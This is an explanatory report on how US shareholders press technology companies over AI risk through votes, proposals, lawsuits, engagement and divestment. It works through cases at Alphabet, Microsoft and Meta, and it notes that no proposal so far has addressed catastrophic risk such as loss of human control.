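# Shareholder campaigns on AI safety at technology companies

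## What shareholders can do to press a company

In shareholder campaigns on AI safety, investors try to make technology companies take more care over the artificial intelligence they build, sell and use. They seldom own enough of a company to give it orders, so they use their rights as shareholders to vote, sue and sell their shares. American investors have used these methods since at least the 1970s to press companies about weapons, pollution, racial equality and executive pay. The rules that matter are mostly US rules, because most of the large AI companies with public shareholders are American.

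### Who runs a listed company

Shareholders own a company but don't manage it. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the business or directs the people who do, and the board normally chooses the chief executive and other officers. That law covers companies incorporated in Delaware, which in 2024 included about 65% of those in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026). Shareholders elect the directors and can usually remove them by a vote of the majority of voting shares. They cannot dismiss a chief executive, cancel a product or set a research budget, so an investor who wants any of those things has to persuade the board or change who sits on it.

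Shareholders vote mainly at the annual meeting, which most companies hold in the spring. They elect directors, approve the choice of auditor, cast a non-binding vote on executive pay and vote on any proposals from other shareholders. Before the meeting, the company sends out a proxy statement, which lists the matters to be decided and the board's recommendation on each. It also sends a proxy card, on which a shareholder authorises someone else, ordinarily a company official, to cast the votes as instructed. Because few shareholders attend, the outcome is largely settled by proxy before the meeting opens. About 90% of institutional investors vote, compared with between a quarter and a third of individuals, according to *Prepping for Proxy Season*, a guide from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator.

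### Advisory and binding votes

Votes to elect directors are binding, but shareholder proposals, which are requests that shareholders put to a vote at the annual meeting, are nearly always advisory. The board may ignore an advisory proposal even if a majority supports it. State law leaves management to the board, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US securities markets, concluded long ago that shareholders generally cannot order a company to act, though they may recommend that it do so. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that about 98% of proposals in a typical year are advisory.

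Bylaws are the main exception. These are a company's internal rules on matters such as meetings and board size, and in most states shareholders can amend them without the board's consent. But in *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that shareholders may use bylaws to set how a board makes decisions, but not to dictate the decisions themselves. Under that reasoning, a bylaw forbidding the release of a particular AI model would very probably be invalid. The law is less settled on whether a bylaw could require the full board to vote before each major release.

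An advisory vote gets much of its force from the threat that shareholders will vote against directors who ignore it. In 2000 ISS, a proxy adviser (a firm that advises institutional investors how to vote), began generally recommending votes against directors who had not acted on a proposal that won a majority. Its rival Glass Lewis expects some response from the board once support passes 30%. One study of proposals that won majorities between 1997 and 2004 found that the share that companies carried out nearly doubled after 2002, to more than 40%. Those proposals mostly concerned takeover defences and voting rules, and a board may well resist harder when shareholders ask about the company's main product.

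A company may make changes even after its shareholders overwhelmingly reject a proposal. In 1970 activists put two proposals to the shareholders of General Motors, one to enlarge the board and one to create a committee on corporate responsibility. Both got less than 3% of the vote. Within months the company appointed its first African-American director and set up board committees on its environmental and social efforts. Carmakers were also facing public anger over safety and smog at the time, so nobody can say how much the vote contributed.

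### From private talks to selling the shares

The mildest tool is a private conversation with managers or directors. Any shareholder can ask for one, which takes some staff time, but the company doesn't have to agree to it or act on it. Large shareholders get these meetings more easily but have grown warier of them. In February 2025, SEC staff cast doubt on whether a big investor that engages with management can keep using the ownership report meant for passive holders. Zepralka, Perry and Walsh (2026) report in *The 2026 Proxy Season* that many passive investors changed how they deal with companies as a result.

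A public letter takes little more than drafting and some publicity. The company can still ignore it, but employees, journalists and other shareholders will know what the investor asked for and whether the company answered.

Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a company must print a qualifying shareholder proposal in its own proxy statement and let shareholders vote on it. An investor who has held as little as $2,000 of shares for three years can file one. The main expenses are drafting and, if the company resists, legal advice. In September 2026 the SEC proposed repealing the rule (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)*, 2026), and opponents were still lobbying Congress in December (McRitchie, *Lobby Day*, 2026). The vote isn't legally binding, but the prospect of one gives investors bargaining power. They often withdraw proposals in return for a promise from the company, and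 in 2021 they withdrew a record 49% of those on environmental and social subjects. Their position has weakened since. In 2026 there were 146 votes on such proposals, none of which passed, and average support was about 10% (Saffari, *2026 Proxy Season Review*, 2026).

A vote-no campaign tries to persuade shareholders to vote against sitting directors without offering rivals. Any shareholder can start one, and the cost depends on its scale. *Activists Say 'Yes' to 'Vote No' Campaigns in 2025* (Gonzalez-Sussman and Davis, 2025) describes a range from a single press release, at minimal cost, to a full campaign using the investor's own proxy card. The investment firm H Partners spent about $1.5 million on a full campaign at the motorcycle maker Harley-Davidson. The vote's effect depends on the company's election rules. Under plurality voting, a director without a rival can win with one vote. Nearly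 90% of the S&P 500 had moved to majority voting by 2017, and where a company pairs that with a resignation policy, a director who falls short must offer to resign. The remaining directors then decide whether to accept. At the freight company Forward Air in 2025, the chair failed to win a majority and left. Harley-Davidson's directors all kept their seats, but within three months the company had announced a new chief executive from outside and a new chair.

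Nominating rival candidates goes further, because the winners join the board and vote on its decisions, though other directors can still outvote them. Since 2022 shareholders have been able to pick from both sides' candidates on one card. The cost rules out most investors. *Counting the cost of a proxy fight* (Booth, 2025) put the average budget for 2025 at around $1.8 million for the challenger and $4.6 million for the company, with challengers who won at least one seat spending nearly $5 million. The two largest fights that year, at U.S. Steel and the oil refiner Phillips 66, cost the challengers roughly $36.5 million and $33 million. Most disputes end in a deal before a vote. Of 98 activist campaigns that concluded in 2026, Saffari found that six reached a vote, and 57 of the 58 board seats that activists gained came through settlements. Hedge funds pay these sums because they expect to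 recover them through a higher share price. A campaign that would mainly benefit the public could not recover its costs this way.

A lawsuit can produce an order that the company must obey. Shareholders usually bring a derivative suit, in which they sue directors or officers on the company's behalf for breaching their duties to it. A small holding can be enough, and the lawyers often work for a fee that the court awards if they succeed, but the case may take years. Two Michigan pension funds led a derivative suit, filed in 2021, against Google executives and directors over the company's exposure to antitrust claims. In the settlement, Google's parent, Alphabet, agreed to create a separate board committee on risk and compliance, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The court kept the power to enforce the terms when it entered judgment in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet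 Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025). The $500 million in that headline may overstate what the suit achieved, because the judge pointed out in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that Alphabet had committed to spend that amount on compliance in total, not on top of existing plans.

A suit also requires a breach of duty, and a decision is not a breach just because it turned out badly. Delaware's courts defer to directors who act loyally and carefully, as the state explains in *The Delaware Way*. Shareholders would find it hard to win a suit against directors who studied a danger from an AI system and went ahead anyway.

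Any shareholder can sell their shares, at the cost of a trading fee and any gains they then miss. This step comes last because it ends the investor's say as a shareholder, and it is probably not the most forceful one. The company loses no money directly, because someone else buys the shares. It suffers only if so many investors stay away that raising new capital becomes more expensive. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) calculates that effect from how much capital socially conscious investors hold, how much of the economy they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest of the market. It finds that, on current data, the effect is too small to matter much. The effect is smaller still for a company that pays for its data centres out of profits.

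*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling shares with engagement in a theoretical model. If most investors care even slightly about social harm, engagement reaches the best outcome for society, whereas selling does so only if all investors care a good deal. If most investors are purely selfish, selling works better, though neither approach generally reaches the best outcome. The case for engagement therefore depends on what a majority of investors wants, and at some technology companies the majority of investors does not hold a majority of the votes.

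### Dual-class shares

Those companies have dual-class shares, a structure in which some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than others. For example:

- A founder holds 10 million shares with ten votes each; the public holds 90 million shares with one vote each.
- The founder owns 10% of the company and casts 100 million of the 190 million votes, or about 53%.

If every shareholder except the founder backed a proposal, it would get 47% of the vote and fail. The founder alone could also re-elect every director. Shareholders can still sue or sell their shares, since neither depends on winning a vote.

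### Who the investors are

Index fund managers such as BlackRock hold shares in nearly every large company because their funds copy a market index, so they cannot simply sell a company they dislike. They rarely file proposals, but their votes often decide the result. Some also sell services to these companies, such as running staff retirement plans, which gives them a reason to be lenient with management. The savers whose money they invest have little say. Zingales told Daniela Blei, in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, that institutional ownership makes it hard to communicate preferences to a company.

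Public pension funds, which invest for decades, began filing proposals in large numbers in 1986, mostly about takeover defences, board independence and pay. The biggest are universal owners, meaning they hold so much of the market that harm one company does to others reduces their own returns. That gives them a financial reason to worry about an AI accident even if the company responsible did not pay for most of the damage. By 1994, union pension funds had overtaken public funds as the most frequent institutional filers. Business groups accused the unions of seeking leverage in wage bargaining, although most union proposals resembled those of the public funds. Unions also have an interest in how AI affects jobs.

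Some socially responsible funds accept a lower return in exchange for better conduct, while others argue that better conduct improves returns after accounting for risk. Religious orders, many of which work together through the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, make moral as well as financial arguments. Both groups tend to hold small stakes, so they depend on persuading larger investors.

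Conservative groups such as the National Center for Public Policy Research and the National Legal and Policy Center mostly oppose companies' diversity and climate programmes, but some of their proposals concern the risks of AI. Conservative groups filed roughly half of the environmental and social proposals of 2026, by Saffari's count, but Zepralka and colleagues put average support for such conservative proposals at about 1.2%.

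Activist hedge funds buy a stake to raise the share price, and they have the money for a board fight. Their interest in AI has so far not been about safety. Several high-profile campaigns in 2026 were about adopting AI, improving efficiency and cutting costs, according to the data firm Diligent.

### Two meanings of AI safety

"AI safety" in the broad sense covers any harm that AI may do, including misinformation, privacy breaches and unfair decisions. Catastrophic AI risk is a narrower term for the risk of very large harm from advanced AI, such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of human control. Most shareholder campaigns so far concern AI safety in the broad sense. Zepralka and colleagues counted 20 AI proposals in the 2026 season, up from 12 in 2024. Many were about how companies use AI, how boards oversee it and what ethical guidelines apply. Others dealt with misinformation, data privacy,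 energy demand, military uses and the effect of automation on workers. Of the topics they list, military use comes closest to catastrophic risk, and none is loss of human control.

None of the proposals voted on by June passed. Support ranged from 0% to 26%, with a median of about 10%. Those figures are weak evidence of how investors would vote on catastrophic risk, because few have had the chance to vote on it. The two senses overlap in places. A board committee with real authority over AI could deal with both, but a report on data privacy would not address the risk of a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

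### What pressure must do to work

Pressure has to reach someone who can decide the matter. At a company with one dominant founder, that may be the founder and hardly anyone else. The decision-maker then needs a reason to agree, which could be the threat of a lost directorship, a lawsuit or embarrassment in front of staff and customers, or an argument that more care serves the company. The request also has to be one that would reduce risk if granted, and campaigners can forget this when they are focused on winning. A hedge fund that gains two board seats to speed up the use of AI has applied effective pressure and may have made the company more dangerous. A company can also publish the ethics report its shareholders wanted, at little expense, and go on testing and releasing its models as before.

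## Choosing what to ask an AI company for

The wording of a demand largely decides how much a company must do to meet it. Suppose an investor fears that a company's next AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. The investor could turn that fear into any of these requests:

- Publish a report on how the company tests its models for this ability.
- Pay an outside body to assess the tests, and publish what it finds.
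- Give a committee of the board written responsibility for the risk.
- Adopt a policy on what the company will do if a model fails the tests.
- Hold back any model that fails until safeguards bring the risk below a stated level.

A company can meet the requests near the top without making anyone safer. The requests near the bottom reach further into management's work, so boards tend to fight them harder and have better grounds for keeping them off the ballot.

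### What each kind of demand would change

Most AI proposals ask for a report. A report can tell shareholders something they couldn't otherwise find out, and the staff who write it may discover gaps, but it doesn't oblige anyone to close them. Proponents (the shareholders who file proposals) usually let the company leave out proprietary information, so a company could withhold its most worrying test results as proprietary. It could also repackage what it has already published. *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings* (Goldman, 2024) reported that when shareholders asked Meta for a report on AI misinformation in 2024, the board pointed to its "five pillars of Responsible AI" and called the report unnecessary. A proponent can make that answer harder to give by naming the missing facts: which models the company tested, who tested them, what they found and what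 the company changed before release.

In an independent assessment, someone other than management judges the evidence. Its value depends on who picks the assessor, what the assessor may examine and how much the company publishes. Microsoft reviewed the Israeli military's use of its cloud services twice, and only the second review, which followed press reports, found that the military had stored mass surveillance data there. The company published a summary in June 2026. Investor Advocates for Social Justice objects in *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) that the summary omits the method and the specific findings, and that its action steps have no deadlines. A more specific request would have settled those points in advance. A proponent may also need to say what the assessor should measure, because people who assess AI models have far fewer established standards than financial auditors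 do.

A board committee works from a charter, a written statement of its duties. Adding AI to a charter establishes which directors should have been asking questions if something goes wrong, but not what they should decide. A company can comply with a request for this change by adding a couple of words to a list. Accenture's audit committee charter, as quoted by SHARE (2026), a Canadian non-profit that represents investors, names artificial intelligence among the technology risks the committee discusses. That discussion could be a serious review every quarter or ten minutes a year. A stronger request would specify how often the committee meets on AI, whether it can hire its own experts and whether it hears from the safety staff before a major release.

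A policy commits the company to future conduct, and staff, journalists and sometimes courts can check whether it keeps that commitment. But the company can withdraw the commitment. In 2025 Google dropped from its AI principles a commitment not to pursue harmful technologies, including certain weapons and surveillance tools. SHARE complains that shareholders cannot tell whether the board even knew about the change. A proponent could ask that any weakening of a safety policy require the board's approval, and that the board publish its reasons before the change takes effect.

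A limit on use would change the most, but proponents often don't ask for one even when they want it. The non-profit As You Sow wants technology companies to ensure that no new fossil-fuel power is built for their data centres, but in its 2026 proposals it asked only for a report. Its climate and energy coordinator, Kelly Poole, told Raimonde that the size of the vote mattered less than the chance to signal concern and educate other investors (*Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*, 2026). Limits also have loopholes. A company that promised not to "release" a dangerous model might still offer it to selected customers or run it internally, so the wording would have to cover both.

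### The main families of AI proposals

The first shareholder proposal on AI came in 2019 and concerned Amazon's facial recognition software, according to Board Agenda's *US shareholder proposals highlight AI fears* (2024). The advisory firm FTI Consulting counted seven proposals in 2023 and 16 in 2024. Minerva Analytics, which researches shareholder votes, counted 10 in 2024, so the totals evidently depend on what counts as an AI proposal.

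**Misinformation.** Arjuna Capital, a sustainable investment firm, raised the issue of false information from generative AI with Microsoft in December 2023 and with Meta and Alphabet in 2024. Open MIC, a non-profit that works on shareholder campaigns, joined it at Meta and Alphabet. They asked Meta for a yearly report "assessing the risks to the Company's operations and finances, and to public welfare", including how the company planned to remedy the harm and measure its success. Without the words "public welfare", Meta could have confined the report to its own losses.

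By 2026 the request had become firmer. Vancity Investment Management, a Vancouver firm, asked Alphabet to commission an outside assessment of "additional actions the company could take to mitigate the proliferation of false information", according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). The assessment would have produced recommendations for the board to accept or refuse, but the board would still have chosen the assessor, and shareholders would have received only a summary.

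**Transparency and ethical guidelines.** The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions, used its index funds to ask Apple to report on its use of AI and disclose the ethical guidelines it follows when adopting the technology. *Apple investors reject call for ethics transparency on company's AI use* (2024) reports that the unions' reasons included the danger of biased decisions. A company with weak guidelines can satisfy this request by publishing them, since the unions did not ask Apple to adopt better ones.

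**Data sourcing.** The conservative National Legal and Policy Center has asked Alphabet and Meta about the "unethical or improper usage of external data", including personal information and copyrighted works, in building AI. Its proposal follows Arjuna's almost clause for clause, and both cover the risks to operations, finances and public welfare, the steps the company has taken, and how it measures those steps. Groups that agree on little else can therefore file nearly the same request. The subject could overlap with catastrophic risk, since a model learns dangerous biology from its training data, but the proposal is about how a company obtains and uses data, and a company could answer it without mentioning dangerous biology.

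**Military and surveillance use.** Religious investors lead these campaigns. At Microsoft, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary and 55 other shareholders, who together hold more than $300 million of its shares, have asked the company to report on how effective its human rights due diligence is, meaning its checks on whether customers use its AI and cloud services to abuse people's rights. Shareholders are due to vote on the request on 8 December 2026. At the data-analysis company Palantir, the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace asked for an assessment "examining actual and potential human rights impacts" of its products, in a text published by the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, or ICCR (2026). The Microsoft request is more searching in one respect, because it would test whether the company's existing checks catch misuse, which a company cannot show just by describing the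 checks.

**Energy and climate.** Trillium Asset Management, As You Sow and two Christian investors asked Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to explain how each would "meet the climate change-related commitments it has made on greenhouse gas emissions" as AI drives up its demand for electricity. This wording works well because the companies had set the targets themselves, so the proponents needed only to ask whether they still meant to reach them. Safety campaigners could do the same with a company's published promises on testing.

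**Return on AI spending.** SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* describes proposals the group has filed at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle for their 2027 meetings. The group says that none of the largest builders of data centres has disclosed what its AI products earn, or how much they would have to earn to give a competitive return on the money invested, and it wants reports that disclose both. Such reports could help or harm safety, because poor figures might slow the building of data centres but might also push managers to sell new models sooner.

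### The Alphabet audit committee proposal

Alphabet wrote civil and human rights into the charter of its Audit and Compliance Committee in 2020. In October 2025 it split that committee's work by setting up a separate Risk and Compliance Committee, as it had agreed to do when it settled the shareholders' antitrust suit. The new charters left out civil and human rights, so the reform removed a safeguard that other shareholders valued.

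SHARE (2026) responded with a proposal for the June 2026 meeting, filed with the fund manager Parnassus Investments and the Danish pension fund PFA Pension. They asked Alphabet to give the Audit Committee "formal oversight on the responsible development and deployment" of AI and of AI risks to the human rights of users and others. The committee would review Alphabet's AI strategy, the regulatory risks and how the company carried out its own AI policies, and would take significant matters to the full board. An earlier proposal, which appears in a database kept by the UN-backed investor network PRI, would have made the committee responsible for "ensuring management's comprehensive and complete implementation of its AI Principles", whereas the 2026 version asked directors only to review and discuss.

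The proponents argued that the risk was growing with Alphabet's capital spending, which went mostly to technical infrastructure and rose from $52.5 billion in 2024 to $91.4 billion in 2025. They also argued that harm had already begun to cost the company money. Google had agreed to pay $68 million over claims that its voice assistant recorded private conversations, and Google and the chatbot company Character.AI had settled suits over harm to minors. The proponents also listed a €2.95 billion European fine for distorting competition in advertising technology and a settlement over a security bug in the defunct Google+ network. These may show that Alphabet's oversight has failed before, but they are less relevant because neither was about AI.

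The proponents emphasized what other companies do. The proposal named Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast as companies that had assigned AI to a board committee, and SHARE later added Meta and Accenture. They also cited research by Glass Lewis, the proxy adviser, which found that 63% of S&P 100 companies had given AI to a specific committee. This is good evidence that a written assignment is normal, but weaker evidence for choosing the audit committee, because Microsoft uses its environmental, social and public policy committee and Meta uses its privacy and product compliance committee.

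Alphabet's board recommended voting against the proposal. In the proxy statement, it replied that the full board already oversees AI. The Risk and Compliance Committee helps with legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, the Audit Committee looks after finance and infrastructure, and the compensation committee deals with AI talent. The board argued that broad charters let these committees stay "nimble and flexible" as risks change. It also pointed to its directors' technical expertise and to the AI principles, yearly progress reports and technical documents that Alphabet already publishes.

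Some of that was new information. According to SHARE, Alphabet had not explained since the reorganisation which parts of the board dealt with AI, so the proponents obtained a little disclosure before the vote. They replied that an explanation prompted by a proposal is no substitute for a written duty. The board said its Risk and Compliance Committee handled AI risks "as needed", which helps the proponents' case because it leaves open who decides when that is. The full board also includes the chief executive and the two founders, whereas only independent directors sit on the Audit Committee. Assigning AI to a committee would have let directors who do not run the company discuss it among themselves, although Alphabet allows every director to attend committee meetings.

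The board had better reasons to doubt this particular remedy. Alphabet now uses AI in nearly everything it does, so a committee in charge of AI would repeat much of the full board's work. The proponents had also picked the committee that Alphabet had just relieved of compliance duties, even though the new Risk and Compliance Committee seemed the obvious choice. The proposal got only 3.7% of the vote, and Glass Lewis suggests in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that investors may have worried about overloading audit committees.

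If Alphabet had agreed to the proposal, some directors would have had a standing duty to look at how AI affects people's rights, but no duty to order a test or delay a product. The proposal would have covered the danger of a model escaping human control only if the directors chose to treat it as a human rights risk or as part of AI strategy.

### Proposals on catastrophic risk

Web searches found no shareholder proposal about catastrophic AI risk. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Hong, 2025) lists topics including child safety, water use, targeted advertising and weapons development. It does not list loss of human control, outside testing of models, the pace of development or frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' written plans for spotting and handling dangerous abilities in their most advanced models. Glass Lewis mentions no proposal about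 catastrophic AI risk in its account of the 2026 votes at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Such a proposal may still exist, because there might be little record of one that its filer withdrew or that a company kept off the ballot.

The language of some campaigns suggests a different request from the one they make. *'Existential Risks'*, an article republished by Open MIC, is about the misinformation proposals. When Vancity warned Alphabet's shareholders of an "existential threat", it meant a threat to generative AI technology itself. The musician Krist Novoselic, who presented Arjuna's proposal at Microsoft in 2023, criticized the company's pace, accusing it of a "rush to market" without proper guardrails, but shareholders were voting on a report about misinformation.

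Proponents have probably avoided the subject for practical reasons. Most of them came to AI from human rights, labour or climate work and brought those concerns with them. They also build their cases from lawsuits, fines and news stories, which do not exist for a disaster that has not happened. And Anthropic, which was founded out of concern about this risk, had no public shareholders until November 2026.

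Alphabet's reply to Vancity provides material for a proposal. The company named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as independent evaluators it works with, and described the safety evaluations of its Gemini 3 model as its most comprehensive so far. A proponent could ask the board to report, for each major model of the past year, what outside evaluators tested, how long they had, whether they were free to publish and whether Alphabet changed or delayed the release as a result. A proponent concerned about pace could ask who at the company has the authority to postpone a release and how often anyone has used it. Both requests are for facts that a statement of principles would not supply, and both leave the decision with management.

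### Why shareholders might want safety

A proponent of such a request would still need to explain why other investors should vote for it. The simplest reason is legal liability, since an AI product that hurts people can bring lawsuits and fines. So far these costs have been small relative to what the companies spend. Google's $68 million voice-assistant settlement was less than 0.1% of Alphabet's capital spending in 2025. Liability is a stronger argument when investors expect much larger claims, or when directors fear being sued themselves. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the alleged facts suggested the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors who had never discussed the dangers of their company's AI might face a similar claim.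 A committee that kept good minutes of such discussions would protect them, even if it achieved little else.

Reputation gives investors another reason. In October 2025 Google withdrew its Gemma model from a developer platform after a US senator said it had invented serious criminal allegations about her. Business customers are also wary. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes uncertainty about risk as a major barrier to companies adopting AI. But concern for reputation mostly gives a company reason to fix faults that customers can see. It gives much less reason to fix a dangerous ability that a few malicious users might find, or a flaw in a model that only the company's own staff use.

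Tomei and colleagues set out the investor's calculation in a formula:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

Here RAV is the risk-adjusted value of an investment, E(X) is its expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. Safety can raise RAV by preventing losses or by making returns steadier. But E(X) covers only the investor's returns, so the formula leaves out any harm an AI system does to strangers unless a court, regulator or customer makes the company pay for it.

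The universal owner argument brings some of that harm back in, through the other shares such investors hold. Take some invented figures:

- An AI company is worth $4 trillion and the rest of the market $60 trillion.
- Releasing a model early would add $80 billion to the company's value.
- It would also create a 1% chance of an accident that halves the company's value and takes 20% off everything else.

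For shareholders who own only the AI company, the expected cost of an accident is 1% of $2 trillion, or $20 billion, so an early release leaves them $60 billion better off. Investors who own the whole market must add 1% of $12 trillion, or $120 billion, which leaves them $60 billion worse off, so they should want the company to wait. With these figures, universal owners would favour waiting once the chance of an accident passed about 0.6%, while shareholders who own only the company would do so only above 4%.

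The main objection is that shareholders gain from winning the race. Universal owners hold shares both in the companies that are racing and in those that hope to profit from the results. According to *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), the world's largest investors are betting heavily on AI. Even SHARE's *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a United Nations forecast that the AI market will grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion by 2033. Delay could cost these investors a lot. In the example above, if the early release also raised the value of other companies by just over 0.1%, universal owners would gain overall and should want it to go ahead. Nobody can estimate such numbers well enough to settle the matter, and an investor who is already optimistic about AI will tend to choose estimates that favour speed.

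Competition strengthens the objection. If one company delays a dangerous model and a competitor releases an equally dangerous one a month later, the first company's shareholders have given up money and nobody is safer. Universal owners can partly answer this because they also own the listed competitors and can make the same request of all of them, as the climate investors did at three companies and SOC Investment Group did at four. But they have no vote at privately held developers, whether in the United States or China.

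The argument also undercounts the worst outcomes. Shareholders cannot lose more than they invested, so any harm beyond what would bankrupt a company costs them nothing more through its shares. A universal owner loses more, but only through lower share prices. A disaster that killed a great many people in poor countries might barely lower them. Investors who care about that harm have to argue on moral grounds, which the managers who vote on behalf of most savers are usually wary of doing.

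Proponents tend to promise that a company can be careful and still win. Andrea Ranger of Trillium told Raimonde that shareholders wanted a strategy that kept "both climate goals and leadership in the AI economy". The National Legal and Policy Center argues that cleaner data practices would protect Alphabet's position in what it calls the AI arms race. Such claims may be true when the request is for a report or a committee, which takes the company very little time. They are much harder to make when the request would hold back a profitable model. A proponent who wanted that would do better to file the request at several competitors at once and address it to investors who own all of them.

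## Writing letters and negotiating with management

Investors usually take a request to the company before they ask other shareholders to vote on it. They call this engagement, and it ranges from a single email to years of regular meetings with directors. Investors can engage without filing a proposal, but they often do both at once. Under Rule 14a-8, anyone who files a proposal must offer the company times to talk 10 to 30 days after filing. An investor too small to get a meeting otherwise may file a proposal partly to get one, although the company can decline to meet.

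Investors normally start by contacting the investor relations department, which handles a company's dealings with shareholders. Its staff can bring in the colleagues who review AI products or keep investors away from them, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). The Alliance is a non-profit that ranks large companies on their social and environmental conduct.

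Investors who make no progress with the department can write to the board. In November 2026, SOC Investment Group wrote to the directors of the chipmaker Nvidia, calling for significant changes to the board's structure and practices. The group also writes to people outside a company. It urged pension funds to be cautious about SpaceX before its share sale, and it asked the banks handling Anthropic's share sale to postpone it.

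Campaigners tend to seek publicity later, because managers who might have conceded a point in private can find it harder to give way once newspapers have reported the demand. The date of the vote also affects the timing. SHARE and its partners publicised their proposal on Alphabet's audit committee on 5 May 2026, a month before the meeting, when other shareholders were deciding how to vote.

### The 2026 letter to Alphabet

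In April 2026, 42 organisations and 14 individuals sent Alphabet a letter about how governments use its cloud and AI services, as Jessop reported for Reuters. Zevin Asset Management, a Boston firm that specialises in sustainable investing, wrote the letter. It had also filed a shareholder proposal on the subject for two clients, Denise and Gerald Bergman, with other investors as co-filers.

The signatories manage $1.15 trillion between them but held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares. Alphabet was worth roughly $4.4 trillion, according to *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026), so they owned about 0.05% of the company. Their actual stake may be slightly higher or lower, because Zevin has elsewhere attributed the same $2.2 billion to the proposal's 34 co-filers.

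The investors asked for a meeting with management. They wanted to know how Alphabet assesses and reduces the risk that customers will misuse its technology, and how it ensures that government contracts allow it to intervene or cancel if the risk grows. They cited its services to US immigration authorities, its operations in Saudi Arabia and Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. They were more worried because Alphabet had dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in 2025, which left contracts and the board with more responsibility for preventing misuse. Zevin's Marcela Pinilla told Nolan that investors wanted to know whether Google can see what a government does with its tools, and whether it would step in if it found misuse.

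In ImpactAlpha's *Google's business is now dependent on AI*, Pinilla and Lydia Kuykendal of Mercy Investment Services date the letter to 20 April. Alphabet published its proxy statement four days later, but the investors probably already knew the board's answer, because a company must show proponents its opposing statement at least 30 days before filing the final document.

In Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the board answered that another report would be "duplicative and an ineffective use of our resources". It cited a risk council that oversees data governance at Google Cloud, procedures for resisting unlawful or excessive government demands for customers' data, and the Transparency Report, in which Google has counted government requests for user information since 2010. It added that the Risk and Compliance Committee regularly meets the executives responsible for legal and compliance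 matters.

Most of the board's response does not address the question. The Transparency Report shows investors how often governments ask Google for information about its users, but not what an army does with computing power it has bought. The board did not mention Project Nimbus or say whether Alphabet can monitor or cut off a government customer. It may be unable to publish the terms of defence contracts, but it could have described how it reviews them.

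The proponents had made it easier for Alphabet to reply by describing its privacy controls. They built the proposal around gaps in the oversight of "customer and user data", and Alphabet put it on the ballot as a report on data privacy. If the proponents had asked how many government contracts Alphabet had reviewed, refused or ended on human rights grounds, that description would not have been much of an answer.

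Alphabet moved in the opposite direction over the following weeks. On 28 April the Pentagon's AI chief confirmed that the department would expand its use of Google's Gemini model. Lauren Compere of Boston Common, a fund manager that co-filed the proposal, complained to Jessop that investors had given Alphabet "plenty of chances" to talk one-on-one or in small groups.

Zevin then appealed to the other shareholders. In May it published an exempt solicitation, which asks for support but not for authority to cast anyone's votes. Zevin Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026) lists several things that Alphabet does not disclose and that a meeting might have covered: how risky contracts reach the board, what triggers a closer review, and whether directors see risk assessments for particular uses.

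The Anti-Defamation League and JLens, an investment adviser that follows Jewish values, urged shareholders to vote against the proposal, arguing that it singled out Israel. Zevin answered that the request covered governments everywhere and did not ask for a specific assessment of Project Nimbus. That is true of the request, but the supporting statement used Project Nimbus as an example. Naming the contract probably helped the campaign attract attention, but also drew it into a dispute about Israel that had little to do with how Alphabet supervises its customers.

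Shortly before the vote, the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest such fund in the world, said it would support the proposal. On 5 June the proposal received 6.0% support, with about 744 million votes in favour and 11.6 billion against, according to Alphabet's *2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026). A proposal on human rights due diligence had received 4.5% the year before. At the market value Nolan gives, $2.2 billion would buy about 6 million shares, so the signatories can have cast only around 1% of the votes in favour, and nearly all the support came from investors who held far more stock.

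Nolan's article, published the day before the vote, mentions no meeting with management. On the available evidence, the investors gained publicity and some powerful support, but no concession.

### Investor coalitions on AI

The World Benchmarking Alliance has organised a much larger group. In September 2022 it brought together 32 investors managing $6.9 trillion to press 44 technology companies to publish ethical principles for AI. By November 2025 its coalition included 14 civil society groups and 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion. Amundi, Boston Common, Candriam and Fidelity International led it jointly. Small teams of investors approach selected companies, using the Alliance's research on what each company has and hasn't disclosed.

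Within about a year and a half, 19 of the 44 companies had published their first AI principles. Some told the coalition privately that its pressure had prompted or hastened this. But ChatGPT came out two months after the coalition began, while European lawmakers were drafting the AI Act, so many of these companies would probably have published something anyway. The Alliance reports a correlation between its approaching companies and their publishing principles, but gives no figures for similar companies that investors did not contact.

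Principles are also among the easiest concessions for a company to make. Since February 2024 the coalition has asked for more, including strong oversight of how AI is developed and used, evidence of how companies apply their principles to particular products, and human rights assessments of risky uses. Investors have also requested figures on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. This request is the most relevant to catastrophic AI risk, because developers use red-teaming to look for dangerous abilities.

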